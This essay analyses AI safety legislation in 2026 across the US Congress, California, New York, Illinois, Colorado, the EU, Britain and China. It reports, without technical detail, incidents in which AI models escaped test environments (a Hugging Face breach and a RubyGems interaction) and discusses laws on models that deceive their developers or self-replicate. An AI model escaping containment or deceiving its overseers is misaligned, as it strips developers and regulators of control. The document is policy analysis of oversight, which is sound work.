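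The money seems to have affected the donors' standing more than the make-up of Congress. After the Bores race, Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million amid protests from OpenAI employees. In October Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future also can't rely on the people it helped. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election.

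Still, Leading the Future doesn't need a majority to prevent strict rules, because 41 senators can block them. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". The group has just over $20 million left and plans to spend again in 2028, so it could concentrate on the few Republican senators whose votes a safety bill would need.

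### What the laboratories say and what they pay for

OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national rules, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the Brockmans' total political giving at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Brockman gave his own money, so the donations don't prove that OpenAI's public position is insincere. But OpenAI's June blueprint and Leading the Future both aim to override state laws.

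Anthropic's record is more consistent. It has asked for a way to slow frontier development worldwide, and it has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First. According to Sledge, it barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, though such a gift can free up other money for them. Dario Amodei gave Public First another $1 million himself. Anthropic's own draft bill, however, would give only a judge the power to halt a model, an understandable preference after the June suspension.

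Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but he also spent more than $445 million on the election, including about $224 million to help Republicans in Texas. He has many political interests besides AI, but if Republicans had kept their majorities, the House would have stayed under a Speaker who says AI companies can regulate themselves.

Nvidia changed its position most visibly. At the hearing on 3 December, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill, which had much the same aim.

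### Committees and the calendar

Democrats also have to decide which committees will write the rules. The main bills assign work to the Departments of Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy, so several committees can claim jurisdiction. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's work. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland prefers a joint House-Senate panel that would develop broader proposals while the existing committees handled near-term bills, according to Kasanmascheff. Some incoming chairs object that a new panel would complicate work they have already begun.

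The dispute remains open in both chambers. On 1 December Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not said whether he supports a new committee. In the House, Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel, but Semafor has since reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one. Van Hollen's division of labour seems the better plan, because it wouldn't delay the FRONTIER Act or the Kill Switch Act while a new panel hired staff. A select committee would be most useful for investigations, where one well-prepared team could question a company about training, security and self-improvement together.

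The new Congress runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029, and Trump's term ends on 20 January 2029, so every bill this Congress passes will go to him. The best time for a separate AI law is probably 2027, before the presidential campaign takes up members' time and makes each party less willing to give the other a success. After that, sponsors would depend mainly on must-pass bills. Congress usually finishes its defence bill in December, so they would have one chance at the end of 2027 and another at the end of 2028. Wiblin, citing evidence that includes METR's November report, warns that companies might be able to automate AI R&D fully as soon as 2027. If he is right, the new majority could still be negotiating its first defence bill at that point.

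## State laws in California, New York, Illinois and Colorado

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI safety laws, while Congress is still drafting one. The state laws require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and from 2028 Illinois will also require an independent audit every year. None of the three limits how much research a company may hand over to AI. Colorado passed a different kind of AI law in 2024, then replaced it with a weaker one before the original took effect.

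### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage. OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic won some amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting.

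Newsom also convened a group of AI researchers and policy experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests the report may have given Wiener the "green light" to write its findings into his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| Law | Introduced | Governor's decision | Takes effect |
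|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed 29 September 2024 | Never |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | 21 February 2025 | Signed 9 September 2026 | 1 January 2027, with criteria for assessors due by 1 May |
| California AB 1405 | 21 February 2025 | Signed 9 September 2026 | Ban on unregistered audits starts 1 January 2029 |
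| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 was that it selected models by size, but SB 53 does too, so the objection doesn't explain his change of mind very well. Both bills use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bigger difference is that SB 53 doesn't require a shutdown mechanism or forbid the release of a dangerous model.

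The yearly audit requirement lasted longer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for state legislators, notes that an intermediate version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor and send the results to the attorney general. Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Trade groups, including TechNet, had opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it.

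The governor's office said in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law followed the experts' recommendations, filled a gap left by the federal government and offered the country a model. It also promised that the industry could keep growing under the law, a claim that was easier to defend after the strictest duties had been dropped.

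### Loss of control and internal use

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk comes almost word for word from SB 53, including the provision on models that evade their developer's control. But SB 53 has a narrower definition of the incidents that companies have to report. Under the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

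The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably would not have had to report it as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that use deception to defeat their developer's controls, even if nobody is injured. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must not occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it. The breach began in an evaluation, so OpenAI could dispute whether this category applied, as it could under the Kill Switch Act.

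A developer has 15 days to report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally". The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

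The public learns much less. A company must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, so Anthropic's three unreleased models would not need one yet. The internal-use summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on incidents, but it will combine and anonymise the information. Because the law covers only a handful of companies, officials may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

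### Do these laws limit self-improvement?

SB 53 covers catastrophic risk rather than the pace of research, as does the July version of the FRONTIER Act. It does not limit self-improvement or require a company to tell the state what share of its research AI does or how much faster its models are improving. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that understated its rate of progress might not break this rule unless the figure was part of a claim about such risk.

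The framework could still create a limit indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so if a company promised in its framework to stop at a certain level of AI R&D automation, the attorney general could seek a civil penalty if it broke that promise. This gives developers a reason to promise little. A company could also remove a limit just before reaching it, but it would have to publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

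Anthropic has asked for testing that none of the state laws requires. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the Assembly committee's analysis, Dario Amodei called for outside testing of large models for four kinds of risk, including "automated R&D that could accelerate these other risks". He wanted the government to be able to block the release of any model that failed. In 2024, the company had written that it was not obvious what testing regime would be appropriate.

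### California creates auditors but doesn't make developers hire them

SB 813 and AB 1405 set standards for the people who check AI companies. Under SB 813, the state designates "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 sets up a register of auditors and requires them to be independent. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years.

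But the law does not require frontier developers or anyone else to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California, according to the final text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *SB 813* (2026). The main incentive to get one is that a court can take it into account if somebody sues the company over harm from its model, though the audit doesn't settle the case.

Earlier versions of SB 813 offered companies more legal protection. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that private bodies chosen by the attorney general would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Those bodies would have needed plans for dealing with "model autonomy and exfiltration", a topic close to self-improvement. Legislators dropped the presumption and the required plans, and later dropped a proposed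 state commission on AI safety standards.

The state Senate passed SB 813 by 31 votes to 7 in January 2026, when the bill still contained the commission, and approved the final version by 37 to 0 on 30 August. The weaker text probably helped, as did the summer's incidents. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), the governor's office described Newsom's recent actions in the context of AI agents defeating companies' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. The Hugging Face breach helped both bills, but they were already about 17 months old and well advanced by then.

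OpenAI has come to support state oversight, at least in principle. It opposed SB 1047 but supported both bills in 2026, although CIO Dive reported that it would still prefer federal law to require the assessments. This support committed it to little, since neither law requires it to hire an assessor. Its public support for the Illinois bill is better evidence of a change, because that law does require audits.

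The business groups' objections changed too. In a letter opposing AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology associations wrote that AI auditing barely existed and lacked professional standards. When SB 813 proposed a commission to write standards, the Chamber objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise. The Business Software Alliance opposed the final bills because they would give California its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed. Each objection has some merit, but together they would leave a state almost no acceptable way to begin.

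California did require audits in another part of the industry at about the same time. On 10 September Newsom signed SB 1119, which requires companion chatbot operators to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026). Harm to children made the requirement easier to justify, as it had in Congress.

### Newsom's order of 18 September

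Nine days after signing the auditing laws, Newsom ordered officials to implement them faster. His order moved the deadline for SB 813's designation criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that officials must finish the main work on the auditor register by 1 December 2027, about a year before the deadline in AB 1405.

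He also asked for expert recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to state law, which Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) lists:

- placing independent verifiers inside frontier laboratories to conduct regular audits;
- having outsiders verify the safety documents that companies file;
- requiring a kill switch, with continuing checks that it works;
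- making loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face breach reportable.

Newsom was thus considering versions of the audit and shutdown requirements in the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He admitted that "kill switch" means "a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and "kill-switch" framework*).

Even if California adopted all four changes, a company could still automate its research as fast as it liked. A law could have the on-site verifiers report the share of research done without human review. The changes cannot bind companies until the legislature passes a bill. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign one.

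### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Leading the Future later opposed one of its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. The original text would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

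Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the release ban, cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and brought most of the remaining text into line with SB 53. New York kept a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Like SB 53, the amended act does not cap AI R&D automation.

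The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 with public support from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the bill has since become law. It also follows SB 53 closely, including on internal use, but it requires the annual audit that California dropped. Auditors will have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and they must describe any important departure from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The state attorney general can obtain the full report, and the public gets a summary.

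Like the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, the Illinois audits check whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good, so they would help most where the framework makes specific promises. If it required staff to review every change an AI agent made to a training system, for example, an auditor could look for evidence of those reviews. California's register of auditors is due a month before the Illinois audits start, and companies may well use it to find an auditor.

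### Why Colorado retreated

Colorado's anti-discrimination law, SB 24-205, would have required risk assessments for AI used in important decisions such as hiring, housing and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, to take effect in February 2026. In August 2025 the legislature postponed it to the end of June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements", Broadband Breakfast reported.

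By then Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had sued over the original law. The lawsuits may have encouraged the legislators' final retreat, but they can't have started the retreat, because legislators had postponed the law months before the federal campaign against state AI laws began in earnest.

The number of businesses affected is probably a better explanation. Colorado's law would have applied to employers, landlords and lenders, many of which didn't consider themselves AI companies. SB 53 applies to a few very large developers, several of which had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Rules on self-improvement would also apply to few companies, so Colorado may not be a good guide to whether they would survive. But it does show that a distant starting date gives opponents time to weaken a law, which is a reason to worry about the Illinois audits.

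### Federal attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The Senate worked on a version that tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, then voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep it. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because some senators who supported preempting state laws joined the majority once it was clear they would lose. Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill later that year, but gave up.

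On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband programme. It did not stop the states that most wanted to regulate AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and the Illinois and California legislatures passed their bills the following year.

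An executive order can't repeal a state law. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress has to pass that law or authorize an agency to make it. The administration can ask judges to strike down a state law, and it can attach conditions to grants to the extent that Congress allows.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement does not bind courts, so a judge would still have to find a conflict. The executive order had asked the commission to focus on state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. SB 53 fits that description poorly, because publishing a safety framework doesn't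 change a model's outputs.

No court had ruled on the administration's theories by the end of November. Colorado replaced its law before a judge could decide the lawsuits challenging it. In September, attorneys general from 26 states sent Congress a bipartisan letter asking for a ban on preemption, according to WilmerHale.

### Do state laws speed up a federal one?

State laws have made a federal law easier to write. The FRONTIER Act borrowed SB 53's definitions and its quarterly reports on internal use, and improved on it by removing the injury requirement for loss of control. Its sponsors could also point to large companies already subject to similar duties. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who sponsored Colorado's original law, will now be in Congress. WilmerHale expects members like them to try to turn their state laws into federal ones.

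It is less clear that state laws make a federal law easier to pass. Many of the major AI companies have their headquarters in California (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*), so SB 53 already reaches much of the industry, and members of Congress can tell voters that states are already addressing the problem. The state laws also created the dispute over preemption that has divided the FRONTIER Act's sponsors.

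SB 53 partly addresses that argument. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are at least substantially equivalent to California's, and a company can then meet its state duty by following the federal rules. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, Newsom asked legislators to align the state's law with any future federal standards while keeping its "high bar". If other states copied the incident-reporting provision and extended it to audits, companies could get much of the simplicity they want without Congress overriding stricter state laws.

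State laws are already a reasonable substitute for a federal law on disclosure and audits, but a poor one for federal emergency orders. The federal government has the intelligence agencies and controls exports, and a lasting pause would require it to negotiate with China. No state has yet given its officials a power like the Secretary of Commerce's under the FRONTIER Act.

How much the industry wants a single federal law will probably depend on how far state laws diverge. The three frontier laws are now similar enough that one compliance team could handle them all. If California required on-site verifiers and a tested kill switch, separate state rules would cost companies more, and they might accept a stricter federal law in exchange for uniformity. If California legislators introduced such a bill in early 2027 and it moved as fast as SB 53, the governor would sign it that autumn and it would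 take effect in January 2028.

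## The European Union's binding rules and Britain's missing bill

The European Union's AI Act already imposes binding safety duties on the developers of the most capable models, and an EU regulator can fine them. The Act applies directly in all 27 member states and to foreign companies that sell there. In 2024 the British government promised a narrower law on the same companies, but by September 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

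### How the Act reaches self-improving models

The Act has no category for self-improving or highly autonomous AI. It regulates general-purpose models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the proposed Sanders–Casar pause. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* counts fine-tuning and "synthetic data generation" towards the total, which includes the operations one model uses to write training data for the next.

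The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can also raise or lower the compute threshold, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let officials only raise it. The EU's rules would therefore work better than most American proposals if, as METR believes, training compute no longer explains how fast models improve.

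Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to test it, protect it against theft, report serious incidents, and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. Another recital gives examples of these risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models. Recitals guide courts without creating duties, but this one brings the Act quite close to addressing recursive self-improvement.

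The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks for every model with systemic risk: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chapter also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that can create such risks. A signatory therefore has to consider how well its model does AI research, but the Code sets no level at which the company must stop. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable and writes that into its own framework, much as under California's SB 53.

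The Code has better rules on incident reporting than SB 53. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies must report deaths, severe injuries and major cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, and file a first report within two to 15 days. The Hugging Face breach would probably qualify even though it injured nobody.

Signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the first 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), while Meta refused and complained that the Code restricts innovation. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in another way.

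### Five years from proposal to enforcement

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| 14 June 2023 | The European Parliament votes to add duties for "foundation models", an earlier name for general-purpose models | 2.1 |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and the member states agree on a text | 2.6 |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
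| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.3 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 5.3 |

The original proposal mainly concerned AI products in sensitive settings such as hiring and policing. The bill was still under negotiation when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so legislators could add rules for the underlying models without drafting a new bill. Those rules took about three years to get from Parliament's vote to enforcement. SB 53 took about a year in all, though it built on SB 1047.

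The EU's voting rules also helped the Act pass. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, after lobbying by companies including France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. The three countries have almost half the EU's population, above the 35% threshold for blocking a law in the Council, where national governments vote. But blocking also takes at least four countries, so they needed one more. No single person or government could veto the Act the way President Trump could veto an American bill.

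The three governments got part of what they wanted. The duties stayed binding, but legislators left much of the detail to the Code, which the companies helped shape through consultation. Legislators also gave developers a year before the duties began and another year before anyone could enforce them.

Pressure to weaken the Act continued after it passed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, opposed a delay while the Commission was considering a "stop the clock" measure. Two months later the Commission proposed such a measure as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The final version postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European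 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It became law in late July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply.

The Omnibus did not change the starting date for the duties on general-purpose models. It also gave more work to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those duties. A Council of the EU document on the proposal describes centralising oversight of many AI systems built on general-purpose models in the AI Office. The high-risk rules affect thousands of ordinary businesses, as Colorado's abandoned law would have, while the systemic-risk duties affect perhaps ten developers. Companies and governments that wanted relief from the Act therefore had much more to gain from delaying the high-risk rules.

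### What the AI Office has done with its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, inspect models and order a company to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, 3% is about eleven days' revenue. The office can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, which would cost a company more if it had many European customers.

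The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In remarks carried by TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that questions about safety went to roughly ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 others. Chinese companies were among the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) calls such requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

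The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's escapes. Both had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in its notice *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether any had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since. If they answer fully, the AI Office will have more information about these incidents than any American agency can legally demand.

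The reporting duty has already failed once. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file a required report about an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty was in force by then, but the power to punish breaches, which came a year after the duty, was not. The missing report suggests that the duty had little effect during that year.

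It is less certain that the AI Office can keep up. It has just over 140 staff, of whom about 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Before August it also had to rely on companies' goodwill, and it spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June, The Next Web reported. Companies can now be fined for refusing an evaluation, but a large fine on an American developer could provoke the White House. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

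### Does the Act cover models used only inside a company?

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). AI Frontiers concludes that neither the Act nor the Code covers models that a company uses only for its own AI research. Another recital supports this reading by excluding "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights.

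The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this reading because it lists risks from development separately from risks of release. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower position, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

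The official's position would cover the accidents that have alarmed people so far, but not recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out to Soares that the Act is "product legislation", designed around products reaching the market. A company can double its pace of research without putting anything on the market.

The Commission could still reasonably argue that the Act covers a model's development once the model is sold. Suppose a company keeps one model to itself, has it do most of the research for a successor, and sells only the successor. The first model might never fall under the Act, but the second would, and the company would have to assess the risks from its development. The AI Office could then ask how much of the work AI had done and how much of that work people had checked. The Whitesides–Harrigan bill would collect much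 the same figures, but in the EU a company could be fined for refusing to answer. However, the AI Office would get the answers only after the research was finished.

Companies also do their own research with models that are already on sale. The research exemption covers only the period before release, so a developer that runs its experiments with a public version of its model would have trouble arguing that this use falls outside the Act.

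If the Commission found a dangerous degree of automation, its strongest remedy, withdrawing the model from sale in Europe, would not stop a laboratory in California from using it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut down one model and moved to another. He suggested that regulators consider restricting models' internet access until the company fixes the problem, which would at least change what happens inside the laboratory.

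The EU is examining the subject but hasn't promised new law. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Virkkunen told Reuters the same day that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. She may be right about escapes, at least if courts accept the Commission's reading. To address self-improvement, the EU would probably need to amend the Act to expressly cover internal use or strengthen the Code. Changing the Code would be quicker because it doesn't need a vote in Parliament, but companies could refuse to sign the new version, as Meta did with the first.

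### Britain's promise and its testing institute

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which sets out the government's programme, said ministers would seek to legislate. Labour's large majority in the House of Commons gave it the votes to pass a bill, which the unelected House of Lords can usually delay by only about a year.

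In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the new Trump administration. In June it reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which would take at least another year. Combining the two subjects was probably a mistake if the aim was to regulate frontier models soon, because the dispute between AI companies and the creative industries over training data was among the hardest in British technology policy.

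A government update on AI published on 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The committee cannot force ministers to introduce one, and a wide-ranging bill would probably meet more opposition than the narrow one Labour promised.

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models before release. The institute's technical work is widely respected, but it depends on voluntary agreements and has no legal power to demand access to a model, publish findings over a company's objection or stop a release.

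Those agreements also depend on Washington. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that on 11 October the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving the institute early access to models. A British law requiring access would not have removed the block, but it would have given companies a competing legal duty and ministers a stronger position in asking Washington to lift it. The simplest version would be a short bill giving the institute the right to test any frontier model sold in Britain, including earlier versions the company used internally to build it.

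The difficulty of passing a law does not fully explain which governments pass one. The EU passed its law even though it needed agreement among 27 governments and an elected parliament, while the British government, which needed mainly the support of its own members of Parliament, did not try. Even if ministers changed their minds, it might be years before companies had an enforceable duty. The government introduced the Online Safety Act, Britain's last major law on technology companies, in March 2022, and its first main safety duties took effect in March 2025. On that timetable, a frontier AI bill introduced in January 2027 would begin to bind companies in January 2030, after the next general election.

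## China, the US–China dialogue and the talks on autonomous weapons

China issues AI rules faster than the EU or Britain, but they mostly govern services offered to the public and leave companies free to use AI in their own research. In September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Binding both countries to a limit on self-improving AI would require a much fuller agreement. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, the longest attempt to write international rules for highly autonomous systems, began in 2014 and have not yet produced a binding agreement.

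### China's binding rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, writes most of the rules, often with other ministries. It publishes a draft, invites comments and issues the final text without a vote in the legislature.

| Subject of the rules | Draft | In force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | August 2021 | March 2022 | 6 |
| Synthetic media, including deepfakes | January 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
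| Generative AI services | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2024 | September 2025 | 12 |
| Human-like interaction services | December 2025 | July 2026 | 7 |

The newest rules cover services that imitate a human personality and build an emotional relationship with the user, such as companion chatbots. The December draft would have required operators to remind users that they were talking to a machine, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. In July, as the final rules were about to take effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents. The CAC can evidently get very large companies to withdraw a product, but these rules don't address how long an agent may work without a person approving each step.

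China's 2023 rules on generative AI come closer to licensing. A company whose service could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. But the rules exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have an unreleased model do most of its research without breaking the rules. The EU's AI Act may have the same gap.

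The CAC's speed shows how soon a limit on frontier research could take effect if China's leaders wanted one, but it is little evidence of whether they do. The existing rules serve aims the leadership already had, such as controlling online content and protecting children, whereas a limit on research would conflict with its aim of catching up with the United States. China has also been slow to write a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then left it out in 2025.

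### China's guidance on loss of control

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The revised version recommends that people keep the final decision in important uses and that operators have "circuit breakers" for emergencies.

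The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. It also sets no limit on AI R&D automation. But guidance can become a requirement. In February 2024 the same committee published a technical document on the security of generative AI, which regulators later used to assess services before launch. They could use a test for self-replication in the same way, though only for models that a company planned to release.

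### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping at the White House later that week, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

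ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. The White House used the new term "super intelligence" where China's State Council wrote "AI", and it said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

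The two sides' plans for the next meeting overlapped. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described a more detailed agenda in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Under that agenda, the two sides would first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

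UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the governments had confirmed the meeting for the 27th. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced a result or said that the meeting took place. The next obvious occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where Trump and Xi are expected to meet again.

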